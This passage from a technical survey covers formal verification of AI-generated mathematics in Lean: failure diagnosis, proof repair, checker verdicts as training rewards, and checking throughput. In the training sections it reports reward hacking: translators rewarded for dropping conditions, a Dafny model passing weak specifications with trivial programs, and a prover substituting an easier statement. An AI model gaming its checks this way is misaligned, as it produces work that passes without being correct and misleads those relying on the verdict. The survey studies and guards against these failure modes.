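example (a b : ℝ) : a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 > 2 * a * b := by
  linarith
```

Suppose a model uses the tactic `linarith` to try to prove two claims in Lean, that a² + b² ≥ 2ab for all real a and b, and that a² + b² > 2ab for all real a and b. Lean rejects both proofs with the message `linarith failed to find a contradiction`. The first claim is true because a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², which is never negative. `linarith` fails because it handles only linear arithmetic, and replacing it with `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]` completes the proof. The second claim is false whenever a = b, so no tactic can prove it. The message shows only that `linarith` failed, not whether the claim is true. A check can also fail because the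 translation into formal language doesn't compile or is wrong, or because the search runs out of time.

A made-up example shows how much a missing proof should matter. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are right, the prover finds proofs for half of those, and 2% of the 300 wrong ones receive a false certificate. Then 350 right solutions and 6 wrong ones have proofs, so a solution with a proof has about a 98% chance of being right (350/356). Of the solutions without proofs, 350 are right and 294 are wrong, so each still has about a 54% chance of being right (350/644). The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger prover.

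| Right solutions that get a proof | Chance of being right with a proof | Chance of being right without one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 69% |
| 50% | 98% | 54% |
| 95% | 99% | 11% |

With the weakest prover, failing to find a proof hardly changes the original 70%. Failure is strong evidence of a mistake only if the prover nearly always succeeds on correct solutions. A weak prover's successes are also less reliable, because false certificates make up a larger share of its proofs.

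Many failures happen before the proof search starts. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, tracked 1,403 candidate answers to 378 problems from MATH-500. A small translation model produced no usable Lean statement for 53% of them, and Lean rejected the statements for another 18% as ill-typed. For 19%, the statement was well formed but the system found no proof. Lean accepted a proof for the remaining 10%, and no search timed out. Each problem has only one right answer, so most of the candidates must have been wrong, but Lean had not shown which ones.

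### When to answer without a proof

Bourigault and colleagues also studied when a system should trust or ignore a proof. A model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the system grouped equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. It then tried to prove the four most common answers in Lean.

One problem is to find the side length of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y, with one corner at the parabola's vertex. Of the 32 solutions, 28 gave the right answer, 16√3, but its translation failed. One other solution gave 16, and the translator turned this into the theorem 16 = 16, which Lean accepted. A system that always chose a proved answer would choose 16.

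The team's method, CovCal, guards against this with two main measures. **Proved coverage** is the share of solutions whose answer has a proof, here 1/32. The **margin** is the share of solutions with the most common proved answer minus the share with the most common unproved one, here 1/32 − 28/32 = −27/32. If either measure is too low, CovCal does not use the proof. The system can then abstain or take a majority vote, which gives 16√3 here.

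The most common proved answer was right 96% of the time when proved coverage was at least 75%, but only 20% of the time when coverage was below 25%. The 20% figure comes from about ten problems.

To set the cutoffs, CovCal uses 151 problems with known answers. The goal is to be 95% confident that no more than 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it accepts m answers and all are right, the upper limit on the error rate is

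1 − 0.05^(1/m).

This first falls below 15% at m = 19. But CovCal can choose from 125 combinations of cutoffs, and one might do well by luck, so the stricter version replaces 0.05 with 0.05/125. That raises the requirement to 49 accepted answers with no errors. With the small translation model, one split of the data yielded only 35 accepted answers, one of them wrong, so the strict version rejected everything.

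A better translation model largely solved this problem. The small model led to a proof of at least one answer for 28% of the problems, and the strict version found no acceptable cutoff in any of 20 random splits. With Goedel-Prover-V2-8B as the translator, the figure rose to 79%, and the strict version found an acceptable cutoff in 17 of the 20 splits. It then accepted about 48% of the test problems and was right on 98% of those. On a harder set of contest problems, tested with the small translator, CovCal accepted nothing.

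Much of this accuracy probably comes from agreement among the solutions rather than from Lean. High proved coverage requires most solutions to give answers that Lean has proved, which usually means most of them agree. A majority vote was right on 91% of the problems. A rule that answered only when enough solutions agreed, without using Lean, covered 89% of the problems and was right on 97% of those.

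The proofs were often irrelevant because the statements they proved didn't match the original problems. After one person checked 45 examples, the team estimated that only about 43% of the statements proved with the small translator were faithful. For one problem whose answer was 129, the theorem proved was only that some number greater than 125 equals 129.

### Is the mathematics wrong, or only the Lean code?

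A system that wants to fix a failure has to decide which part to change. Leang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MAGENTA*, use a language model to make this decision. Their system works as follows:

1. A **reasoner** writes a solution in prose and gives an answer.
2. A **formalizer** translates the original question and that answer into a Lean statement. If the statement doesn't compile, the formalizer tries again.
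3. A **statement judge** compares the statement with the question and answer. If they don't match, the formalizer tries again.
4. A **prover** writes a Lean proof, using the prose solution as a plan.
5. **Lean and SafeVerify** check the proof and make sure that the prover hasn't changed the statement.
6. If the check fails, an **error judge** reads the solution, the Lean code and the error message. It sends a mathematical error back to the reasoner and a coding error back to the prover.

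DeepSeek-V4-Flash serves as both judges. The error judge has instructions to treat timeouts and unclear cases as coding errors, so the reasoner keeps its answer unless there is good evidence against it.

For example, one problem from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is to count the rearrangements of six numbers that return every number to its place after six repetitions. The reasoner misread six repetitions as seven and answered 1, which would be right for seven. The formalizer worked from the original question, so its statement paired six repetitions with the answer 1. The statement judge correctly accepted this statement because it checks the translation, not the answer.

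The statement was false, so no proof existed. The prover instead submitted a proof for seven repetitions, a substitution that SafeVerify is designed to reject. The error judge attributed the failure to the mathematics, and the reasoner got the right answer, 396, on its second try. The misreading was detected because the formalizer had read the question independently. If it had seen only the written solution, it would probably have copied the mistake.

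When K2-Horizon-7B, a small model, was the reasoner, the error judge attributed 14 failures on AIME 2026 to the mathematics. Four of these came from misreading or miscopying the problem, such as changing 17,017 to 107,017, and another four came from unsupported steps.

### How strong is the evidence for MAGENTA?

Leang and colleagues tested four reasoners on 93 problems from AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament. On their own, the models solved between 69 and 85 problems with one attempt per problem. With MAGENTA, all four solved all 93. K2-Horizon-7B, which had the lowest score on its own, also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with MAGENTA.

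These results show that the system works, but the comparison with single attempts heavily favours it. MAGENTA can request up to 32 solutions per problem, 512 translations per answer and 4,096 proofs per statement. A majority vote over many attempts would have been a fairer comparison. The problems also left little room to measure differences, since Claude Opus 5 solved 92 of the 93 in one attempt.

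The statement judge matters most for avoiding false certificates. The team tested its effect on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, using a cheaper setup that processed attempts in batches:

| | With statement judge | Without statement judge |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with an accepted proof | 19 | 11 |
| Accepted proof and right answer | 19 | 6 |
| Accepted proof and wrong answer | 0 | 5 |

Without the judge, 5 of the 11 certificates (45.5%) were false. Three proved a weakened claim or one with the answer built in, one left out an essential part of the problem, and one mistranslated the geometry. The system also produced fewer proofs, probably because it kept the first statement that compiled, even if that statement was a mistranslation that nobody could prove.

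The rates are very uncertain because there are so few cases. Five out of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 77%. Even with the judge, no errors in 19 is compatible with a rate of up to about 15%, by the same formula that CovCal uses. Because the judge is a language model, the team calls the result a "soft certificate". In a separate analysis of the same 30 problems, the judge rejected 67% of the statements that compiled, so the result depends heavily on the judge.

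Leang and colleagues also compared repair with resampling, which ignores the error message and writes a new proof each time. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each proof attempt succeeds with probability p = 10%, at least one of 16 independent attempts succeeds about 81% of the time. But if the statement is false because it contains a wrong answer, p is 0 and more attempts can't help.

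On AIME 2026, repair solved all 30 problems and resampling solved 29. Resampling missed a problem whose initial answer was wrong, so the difference came from correcting the mathematics, not from fixing Lean code. On the IMO, repair solved all six problems and resampling solved one, but resampling had only 8 to 16 attempts per problem. Repair revised the mathematics 5.7 times per problem on average and needed further attempts to fix the code. The test also removed both kinds of repair at once, so it doesn't show how often the error judge identifies the cause correctly.

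In the rearrangement problem, the final written solution counts permutations by the lengths of their cycles, but the accepted Lean proof uses `decide` to check all 720 permutations. The prover had been instructed not to replace the argument with an exhaustive computation.

Because the written argument counts at the IMO, the team added another judge to compare the solution with the Lean proof and send back incomplete explanations. OpenAI's Codex and a former IMO medallist then marked the written solutions. Their marks are better evidence for those solutions than the Lean check.

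### Checking steps while the model is still working

MAGENTA checks a finished solution. Hermes, the system that Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *HERMES*, describe, lets the model check important steps as it goes. After translating a step into Lean and checking it by back-translation, Hermes tries to prove both the statement and its negation. The model receives one of three results:

- **Proved:** the model can build on the step.
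- **Disproved:** the model should revise its reasoning.
- **Verification failed:** the model should continue with care, because Lean hasn't settled the question.

Some failures become much more informative if the prover also tries to prove the statement's negation. Of the two inequalities above, it could refute the second by setting a = b = 1. If it failed to prove the first, it would report only that verification had failed. A disproof shows that the original claim is false only if the formal statement translates it faithfully.

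Hermes also stores proved steps and adds the most relevant ones as assumptions when it translates later steps. This saves work, but a mistranslated step could affect every later step that relies on it.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Hermes raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 15 to 21 and o3-mini's from 19 to 26. The best methods that chose among five ordinary solutions scored 18 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 25 with o3-mini, three fewer and one fewer than Hermes.

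Extra translation attempts helped more than extra proof attempts in tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 on HARDMath2, a harder benchmark. With one translation attempt per step, raising the number of proof attempts from 1 to 16 improved accuracy only from 15.6% to 16.6%. With four translation attempts per step, the same increase improved accuracy from 23.7% to 31.8%.

Ospanov and colleagues had people check a sample of translated steps, and they judged 86% from MATH-500 and 80% from AIME to be faithful. Hermes found proofs for 87% of translated steps on MATH-500 and 76% on AIME. Geometry was the most common topic among the steps it could neither prove nor disprove. Mathlib has only about 5,800 declarations (definitions and theorems) in geometry, compared with more than 56,000 in algebra.

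### Keeping the parts that work

APOLLO (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) deals with a narrower problem, in which the formal statement is already correct and only the proof is missing. A model's Lean proof may have a good outline but fail because of a few bad lines. APOLLO uses Lean's error messages to find those lines and keeps the rest.

APOLLO first fixes common syntax mistakes, such as commands from an older version of Lean. It then removes the lines that cause errors and puts `sorry` in the gaps until the file compiles. Next, it tries to fill each gap with standard tactics. If they fail, the gap becomes a smaller theorem for the model to prove, and the process repeats. APOLLO then puts the pieces back together and checks that no `sorry` remains. In one example, the first draft had six gaps. Standard tactics filled four, and the model filled the other two in the next round.

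On the 244 test problems of miniF2F, APOLLO helped general models most. The general model o3-mini solved 3.3% of the problems with one attempt at each and 24.6% with 32 separate attempts. With APOLLO, it solved 40.2% using an average of eight attempts. Goedel-Prover-SFT, a specialized prover, solved 64.7% with 25,600 attempts per problem and 65.6% with APOLLO and an average of 362 attempts.

The gain was much smaller for a stronger prover. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B scored 84.0% with 64 attempts and 84.9% when it used APOLLO with about the same number of attempts, a difference of roughly two problems. Doubling the number of attempts without APOLLO also gave 84.9%. APOLLO needs a sound outline, so it is less likely to fix a proof that takes the wrong approach.

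### Is it better to repair a proof or start again?

Repair takes time that a system could spend on new attempts. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on 1,990 theorems. At each step of a proof, their system tried several tactics. When a tactic failed, the system could pass it and Lean's error message to a second model for repair.

| Tactics tried per step | Repairs allowed per tactic | Average time per theorem | Theorems proved |
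|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 55 s | 20.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 84 s | 23.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 116 s | 29.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 192 s | 33.5% |
| 8 | 0 | 201 s | 34.8% |
| 8 | 1 | 367 s | 38.7% |

For the same number of tactics, allowing repairs always helped, and the first repair gave 84% to 96% of the total benefit. But when running times were similar, trying more tactics without repair worked at least as well. Eight tactics without repair proved 34.8% of the theorems at 201 seconds per theorem, while five tactics with one repair proved 33.5% at 192 seconds. The repair model was slower than the model that suggested new tactics, so a faster repair model might change the result.

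Most of the benefit came from repairing simple tactic failures. Repair seldom fixed deeper problems such as type mismatches, where an expression is the wrong kind for its place in the proof.

*OProver* (2026), which describes a prover designed to revise its proofs over several rounds, gives a more favourable picture of repair. It compares different ways of dividing a fixed number of attempts between new proofs and revisions. On most benchmarks, results improved up to 16 rounds per proof. On PutnamBench, the hardest, about eight rounds worked best, because more rounds per proof left too few attempts for new proofs.

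Models may need special training to make good use of error messages. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) made 260,000 broken proofs by altering correct ones, for example by swapping one theorem for a similar one. They trained models on the broken proofs, Lean's error messages and the correct originals. Before this training, a general model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1% of the test proofs in one try. Afterwards it repaired 27.4%, slightly more than a prover eight times its size without this training (26.8%). The test proofs contained the same kinds of artificial errors as the training set, so the gain on models' own mistakes could be smaller.

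Repair can also produce proofs that a model rarely writes from scratch. *Compile to Compress* (2026) compared the text of new proof attempts with the text of attempts revised after error messages, and found systematic differences on most problems. These differences don't make the revised attempts more likely to be correct.

Some failed proofs are poor starting points for repair. *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026) took ten wrong proofs of one theorem and tried to repair each of them five times, with up to 32 revisions per try. Some were usually fixed within a few revisions and others rarely were at all, though results varied between tries. The paper's system uses a language model to compare each revision with the old proof, and keeps whichever looks better.

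## Can the checker's verdict serve as a reward in training?

A proof checker's verdict makes a good training reward when a correct formal statement already exists and the model only has to prove it. Using the verdict to improve ordinary written solutions is harder, because each solution must first be translated into a formal language, and training can reward mistakes in the translation.

### How a verdict changes the model

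In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the score can be 1 if it accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. No person has to grade the attempts, and a convincing but wrong proof scores 0.

A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt i has reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

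Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If Lean accepts two proofs out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each accepted proof then has an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected proof has an advantage of −0.58.

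If Lean rejects all eight attempts or accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model proves a theorem in only 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no proof 92% of the time (0.99⁸), so most of the work on that theorem is wasted.

### Systems that prove a given statement

DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and Google DeepMind's AlphaProof both learned from Lean's verdicts in 2024. AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and was the first AI system to do so with formally checked proofs, according to Tan's *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that AlphaProof needed the equivalent of about 500 days on one Google AI chip per problem to solve 56% of PutnamBench.

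*Seed-Prover* (2025) describes the first version of ByteDance's prover, which wrote a whole proof before sending it to Lean. Seed-Prover 1.5 can instead check one lemma at a time, search Mathlib and run Python. In training, its reward is 1 for a complete proof and −1 otherwise. To avoid wasted attempts, the team removed problems that the model had proved more than three times in a trial, along with those it could not prove under any prompt. The team kept problems that the model could prove only after seeing a summary of its failed attempts, and had it practise them without the summary.

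Over about 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the training problems rose from roughly 50% to nearly 90%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 15 to 10. The trained prover alone solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems (54%). The system's best-known score, 88%, also relies on two other models, one that writes a proof in prose and one that splits it into lemmas.

Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports similar scores for a free model that was also trained with reinforcement learning. General models have since scored higher. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) put such models in a simple loop in which the model edits a Lean file, receives the errors, and continues from a summary of its progress if a checker rejects the result. The table includes FATE-H and FATE-X, two sets of 100 algebra problems at roughly graduate level and PhD-exam level, respectively.

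| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover, July 2025 | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, December 2025 | 88% | 80% | 33% |
| Leanstral 1.5, July 2026 | 87% | 87% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1, October 2026 | 89% | – | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 in h1, October 2026 | 99.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in h1, October 2026 | – | – | 90% |

The computing budgets differ, so small gaps in scores mean little. GPT-5.5 at first missed two of the 672 PutnamBench problems, then solved both with extra attempts. Companies publish little about how they train their best general models, so it is unclear how much of this ability comes from rewards for Lean proofs.

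A developer can also use the verdict as a filter and train a model to imitate the attempts that passed. In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected about 36,000 successful runs by DeepSeek V4 Flash and trained smaller models on them. One with 9 billion parameters solved 22.3% of PutnamBench within eight attempts. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) did use reinforcement learning, and its model, with 560 billion parameters, solved 28.9% within 32 attempts. The two systems differ in too many ways to show which kind of training works better, but a small model can clearly learn a lot by imitation.

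### JURY-RL: rewarding written solutions

All of these systems start from a formal statement and produce Lean code. To reward a solution written in prose, a system has to translate at least the problem and the answer. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, do this for problems that have no answer key:

1. The model writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A second model translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, with up to eight tries. A third checks that the translation matches the problem.
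3. A prover model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof.
4. If Lean accepts one, every solution with the candidate answer gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
5. If the prover finds no proof, the system uses a fallback reward called ResZero.

Let δ be 1 if Lean accepts a proof and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ be the answer in solution i and â the candidate. The rule is

rᵢ = δ · [aᵢ = â] + (1 − δ) · ResZeroᵢ,

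where the square bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't.

ResZero slightly penalizes the candidate and ranks the remaining answers by popularity. Let α be the candidate's share of the solutions, and let c be a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments. For each solution with a different answer, zᵢ is the share of the *other* non-candidate solutions that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of these shares. The fallback rewards are

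- for the candidate answer: −cα + cα²
- for any other answer: α(zᵢ − z̄) + cα²

In the earlier problem, children share 12 candies and get 4 each. Suppose four solutions give 6, three give 3 (the right answer) and one gives 8. The candidate is 6, and the prover finds no proof. Here α is 0.5. Each solution that gives 3 matches two of the other three non-candidates, so its zᵢ is 2/3. The solution that gives 8 has a zᵢ of 0, and z̄ is 0.5.

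| Answer | Solutions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0858 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

Training now favours the right answer, 3, only because it was the second most common answer. If three solutions had answered 8 and one had answered 3, the right answer would have had an advantage of −2.42.

The fallback can also do harm when the prover misses a proof of a right answer. Suppose the right answer is 3, five solutions give 3, three give 6, and the prover fails to prove 3. The rewards are tiny, −0.0023 for 3 and 0.0039 for 6, but GRPO divides them by their similarly small standard deviation. The advantages become −0.77 for the right answer and 1.29 for the wrong one, the same as if Lean had proved that the answer was 6.

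### How well did JURY-RL work?

Chen and colleagues trained three small models on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They compared JURY-RL with several other rewards, including agreement with the majority, a language model's verdict (Qwen2.5-72B) and a match with the answer key. The table shows average scores across five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Majority | Model judge | JURY-RL | Answer key |
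|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 27.2% | 34.9% | 37.3% | 39.1% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.6% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 32.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 43.1% | 43.8% | 46.9% | 48.4% |

Training with JURY-RL worked about as well as training with the answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's figures are inconsistent about which was better, since a separate summary gives 48.1% for JURY-RL and 46.6% for the answer key. JURY-RL had a clearer advantage when each model could try a problem several times. All three models were more likely to get at least one right answer after training with JURY-RL than with the answer key, by 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

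The team also tried other fallbacks for when the prover failed to prove the majority answer. Rewarding that answer anyway reduced two of the three models' scores on the AIME contest problems to zero. Giving no reward worked nearly as well as ResZero, which scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher on average across nine benchmarks. So most of the benefit came from not rewarding unproved answers.

In training with Qwen2.5-7B, the prover found a proof for 53% of the candidates at the start and 71% after 400 steps. In 5% to 9% of the groups, the candidate was wrong but a less common answer was right. Checking the second and third most common answers as well did not improve the final accuracy.

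These results may not carry over to stronger models or harder problems. The translator and the prover each had 32 billion parameters, many more than the models in training, and MATH problems are fairly easy to translate. On AIME 2025, the translator produced a well-formed statement for only two thirds of the problems. JURY-RL rewards only the answer, so a solution that reaches a proved answer through bad reasoning gets the same reward as a sound one.

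### Filtering synthetic solutions

In *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to check the reasoning too. They had a model invent questions, and two versions of GPT-4o solved each one. GPT-4o then translated the question and the steps of each solution into Lean. When the Lean code failed to run, GPT-4o revised it up to five times, which raised the share of code that ran from 60% to 87%.

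The team used Lean's verdicts to decide what to do with each pair of solutions. They trained the model to imitate both solutions if Lean verified both, and to prefer the verified one if Lean refuted a step in the other. They discarded the pair if both failed. This left 3,508 examples.

Llama-3.1-8B improved only slightly, from 82.4% to 83.8% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Training it to imitate only the verified solutions gave 81.6%, below both the 82.2% from imitating all solutions and the original 82.4%. Filtering alone therefore didn't help here, although the filtered set was also smaller. The score rose only when the model also learned from the contrast between verified and refuted solutions, and even that gain could be partly luck because the differences are only one or two points.

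### When training rewards a bad translation

JURY-RL keeps its translator fixed. Training the translator on Lean's verdicts as well would be risky, because it could be rewarded for mistranslations that make wrong answers provable. In the candy problem, for example, the wrong answer 6 becomes provable if the translation omits the condition that each child gets 4.

Suppose a translator writes the faithful version six times and the incomplete one twice, and gets a reward whenever Lean accepts a proof. The rewards are the same as in the first GRPO example, so the two incomplete translations have an advantage of 1.73 and the six faithful ones −0.58. Training therefore makes the translator more likely to drop the condition. Training on the right answer, 3, doesn't correct this, because both versions are then provable. A translator could also learn silent correction from the same incentive.

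A model can also exploit a fixed formal statement that is too weak. Tan trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language that can automatically check whether a program meets a formal specification. The share of programs that passed rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some of the gain came from exploiting weak specifications. For example, if a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its work using the checker's feedback. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

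A prover can similarly earn rewards from formal statements with contradictory conditions. Checks on the finished proof don't catch this, so someone has to check the statements before training starts.

Even a fixed translator makes mistakes that a model could learn to exploit in training. About 15% of the answers that JURY-RL's Lean pipeline approved were wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the translation and the step that checks it. The error rate stayed roughly constant during training, so the models don't seem to have learned to exploit the mistakes.

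### Lean or a trained grader?

DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) takes its reward from a language model trained to grade written proofs. The grader looks for gaps and gives a score, and a further check tests whether the reported gaps are real. This works for any mathematics that people can write down, including areas that Mathlib barely covers, and requires no translation into Lean. According to *Seed-Prover 1.5*, DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved near-perfect scores on the 2024 Putnam contest when formal provers were far behind. GPT-5.5's result on PutnamBench suggests that this gap has since nearly closed for contest problems.

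A trained grader can accept wrong proofs, and training then makes such proofs more common. In the AdvancedMathBench test described earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of valid proofs and 62.1% of invalid ones. Suppose a grader with those rates marks 1,000 attempts at hard problems, of which 200 are valid. It rewards 193 valid proofs and 497 invalid ones, so 72% of the rewards go to wrong proofs. The AdvancedMathBench test used proofs that were hard to grade, and a specially trained grader would probably do better. But wrong proofs get the largest share of rewards on hard problems, where most attempts are wrong.

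Direct comparisons favour Lean over general models with no special training as graders. In the JURY-RL experiments, 84.5% of the answers that the Lean pipeline approved were right, compared with 75.9% for the Qwen judge. However, the judge approved 96.1% of the right answers, while Lean approved 88.0%. Training on Lean's verdicts led to scores 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points higher than training on the judge's, although Lean's checks took longer. Leang and colleagues checked 54 solutions by hand. Of the 37 that Lean verified, 5 were wrong, compared with 12 of the 37 that OpenAI's o1-mini accepted. Neither team tested a trained grader like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, so it remains unclear whether Lean or such a grader would provide the better reward for a strong model.

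Training can also combine the two kinds of reward. The Seed-Prover 1.5 team trained a model to turn a written proof into a Lean outline whose lemmas still have `sorry` in place of their proofs. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas, but not whether the lemmas are true, so language models judge that. An outline gets a reward of 1 only if it has at least three lemmas, Lean accepts its structure, and the quality score from the language models is at least 0.7. Otherwise it gets −1. If the language models approve a false lemma, the prover may waste time on it, but the system can't finish with an invalid proof, because Lean must still check a proof of every lemma.

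## How fast is a check, and what does it take to run one?

Lean usually checks a finished proof of a contest problem in about a second if Mathlib is already in memory, and in five seconds or more if it has to load the library first. Finding the proof takes far longer, from about a minute to several days. Even short checks add up in training, where a single batch can contain thousands of attempts. A mathematician who wants to check a paper also has to deal with missing definitions, changing software and formal statements that someone must read.

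### Where the time goes

The Lean file for the theorem about odd numbers begins with `import Mathlib`, so Lean loads the library first. It then elaborates the file, working out the type and exact meaning of every expression and running the tactics to build a proof term. As *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains, this stage also records the proof state and any error at each tactic. Finally, the kernel checks the term.

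In *AXLE* (2026), Xin, Schneidman and colleagues timed checks of 5,000 AI-written proofs of contest problems on an eight-core machine, running eight checks at once. The median check took 5.14 seconds when Lean was started afresh for each proof and 0.75 seconds on a server that kept Mathlib in memory, so loading the library accounts for roughly 4.4 of the 5.14 seconds. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that the same change cut about 10 seconds from each check.

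The kernel usually accounts for a small share of the checking time. The verified kernel con-leche needs about 100 seconds with eight threads to check all of Mathlib, or about 2 milliseconds of processor time for each of the library's roughly 400,000 theorems and definitions. Most of the remaining time therefore goes to elaboration, especially to tactics that search for a proof, such as `nlinarith`.

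| Stage | Measured time |
|---|---|
| Load Mathlib | 4 to 10 s |
| Elaborate a contest proof and run its tactics | Under 1 s for most, over 6 s for one in ten |
| Kernel check | About 2 ms per theorem or definition |
| Search for a proof | A minute to several days |
| Compare two short translations with Z3 | Under 1 s |
| Find a certificate with Macaulay2 | A few seconds |

The last two figures come from the tests on Texas law and on algebraic geometry described earlier. Neither tool has to load anything like Mathlib, so simple calls tend to be quick, but both can run for a very long time on a hard problem.

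Anyone planning for many checks needs the average time, which can be much longer than the median. In the test by Xin and colleagues, the server with Mathlib in memory finished 2.13 proofs per second while working on eight at a time. Each proof therefore took an average of 8/2.13, or about 3.8 seconds. A few slow proofs made this average five times the median.

Stricter checks take longer. On 1,000 requests from AXLE's users, SafeVerify took a median of 10.1 seconds and comparator 95.7 seconds, partly because both reload the library and send every stored theorem through the kernel again. AXLE's own strict check took 0.97 seconds. It detects `sorry`, extra axioms and changed statements, but it relies on every theorem having gone through the kernel normally, so a metaprogram could get around it, though none did in the sample. AXLE and comparator agreed on all 938 requests that comparator finished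 within ten minutes, although they accepted only 58 of them.

### Loading Mathlib once

*Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) describes the server that took 0.75 seconds in that test. The server splits each incoming file into a header, which contains the imports, and a body. It looks for an idle Lean process that has already loaded the same header and sends it only the body. When the server needs room for a new header, it discards the process that has gone unused the longest. Each of these processes uses only one core, so the server runs one per core.

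The team compared it with two other tools on 9,419 valid proofs. The table shows the total time in minutes and seconds.

| Cores | leanclient | LeanInteract | Kimina Lean Server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 109:55 | 87:35 | 42:40 |
| 16 | 56:58 | 45:51 | 21:48 |
| 32 | 30:16 | 24:11 | 11:33 |
| 64 | 18:01 | 12:56 | 7:56 |

Reusing imports roughly halved the Kimina server's total time on 64 cores, from 928 to 476 seconds. The paper gives the faster result as 0.051 seconds per proof, which is the total time divided by the 9,419 proofs. Because 64 processes ran at once, each proof occupied a core for about 3.2 seconds on average (476 seconds × 64 cores / 9,419 proofs).

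Running more checks at once than there are cores doesn't help. When Xin and colleagues went from 8 checks at a time to 16 on their eight-core machine, AXLE still finished 2.09 proofs per second, but the median wait rose from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds.

Reusing a process is risky because a bad file can crash it or leave behind state that affects the next check. AXLE runs each request in its own sandboxed process, which starts with Mathlib already loaded. Compared with the Kimina server, this made the median check 0.3 seconds slower and lowered throughput by only 2%.

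Larger systems spread the work over many machines. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a prover that includes in each request everything needed to rebuild the current state of a proof, so any machine can handle any request and operators can add or remove machines as demand changes. These machines need only ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the model.

### Avoiding repeated work during a search

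A prover often tries many ways to finish the same proof, and rechecking the whole file each time repeats work on the parts that haven't changed. *Pantograph* (2024) presents an interface that lets a program run one tactic at a time, which suits a search that branches at each step. Dos Santos and colleagues describe it as single-threaded and not designed for large volumes of checks, and they left it out of their speed comparison.

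*LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) introduces LeanProbe, a tool that works on one theorem at a time. It checks the imports and everything above the theorem once and saves the result, so each new attempt starts from that saved point. Failed attempts don't change the saved point. When an attempt succeeds, LeanProbe adds the theorem and moves on to the next.

In tests by Milikić and colleagues, a LeanProbe check took 0.03 to 0.05 seconds, while checking the full file took 1.5 to 2.6 seconds. Once the saved point is ready, LeanProbe can therefore run 20 to 33 checks per second, one after another. In a more realistic test, with five theorems in a file and both failed and successful attempts, it was 9 to 14 times as fast as rechecking the growing file. The test files were short, and LeanProbe does not speed up slow tactics, so one that takes 20 seconds will still take 20 seconds.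 LeanFlow, the team's larger system, also rebuilds the whole project at the end in the standard way.

*VERITAS* (2026) uses a simpler method that needs no saved state. It puts several attempts into one file under different names and runs Lean once. Lean's messages include line numbers, which the system uses to match each error to its attempt. If loading Mathlib takes 4.4 seconds and each attempt takes 0.75 seconds, eight separate runs take 8 × (4.4 + 0.75) = 41.2 seconds, while one combined run takes 4.4 + 8 × 0.75 = 10.4 seconds.

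### How long does a training batch take?

Suppose a training batch contains 512 problems with 16 attempts at each, which makes 8,192 proofs to check. If each proof takes an average of t seconds of a worker's time, and W workers share N proofs evenly, the batch takes

T = N × t / W.

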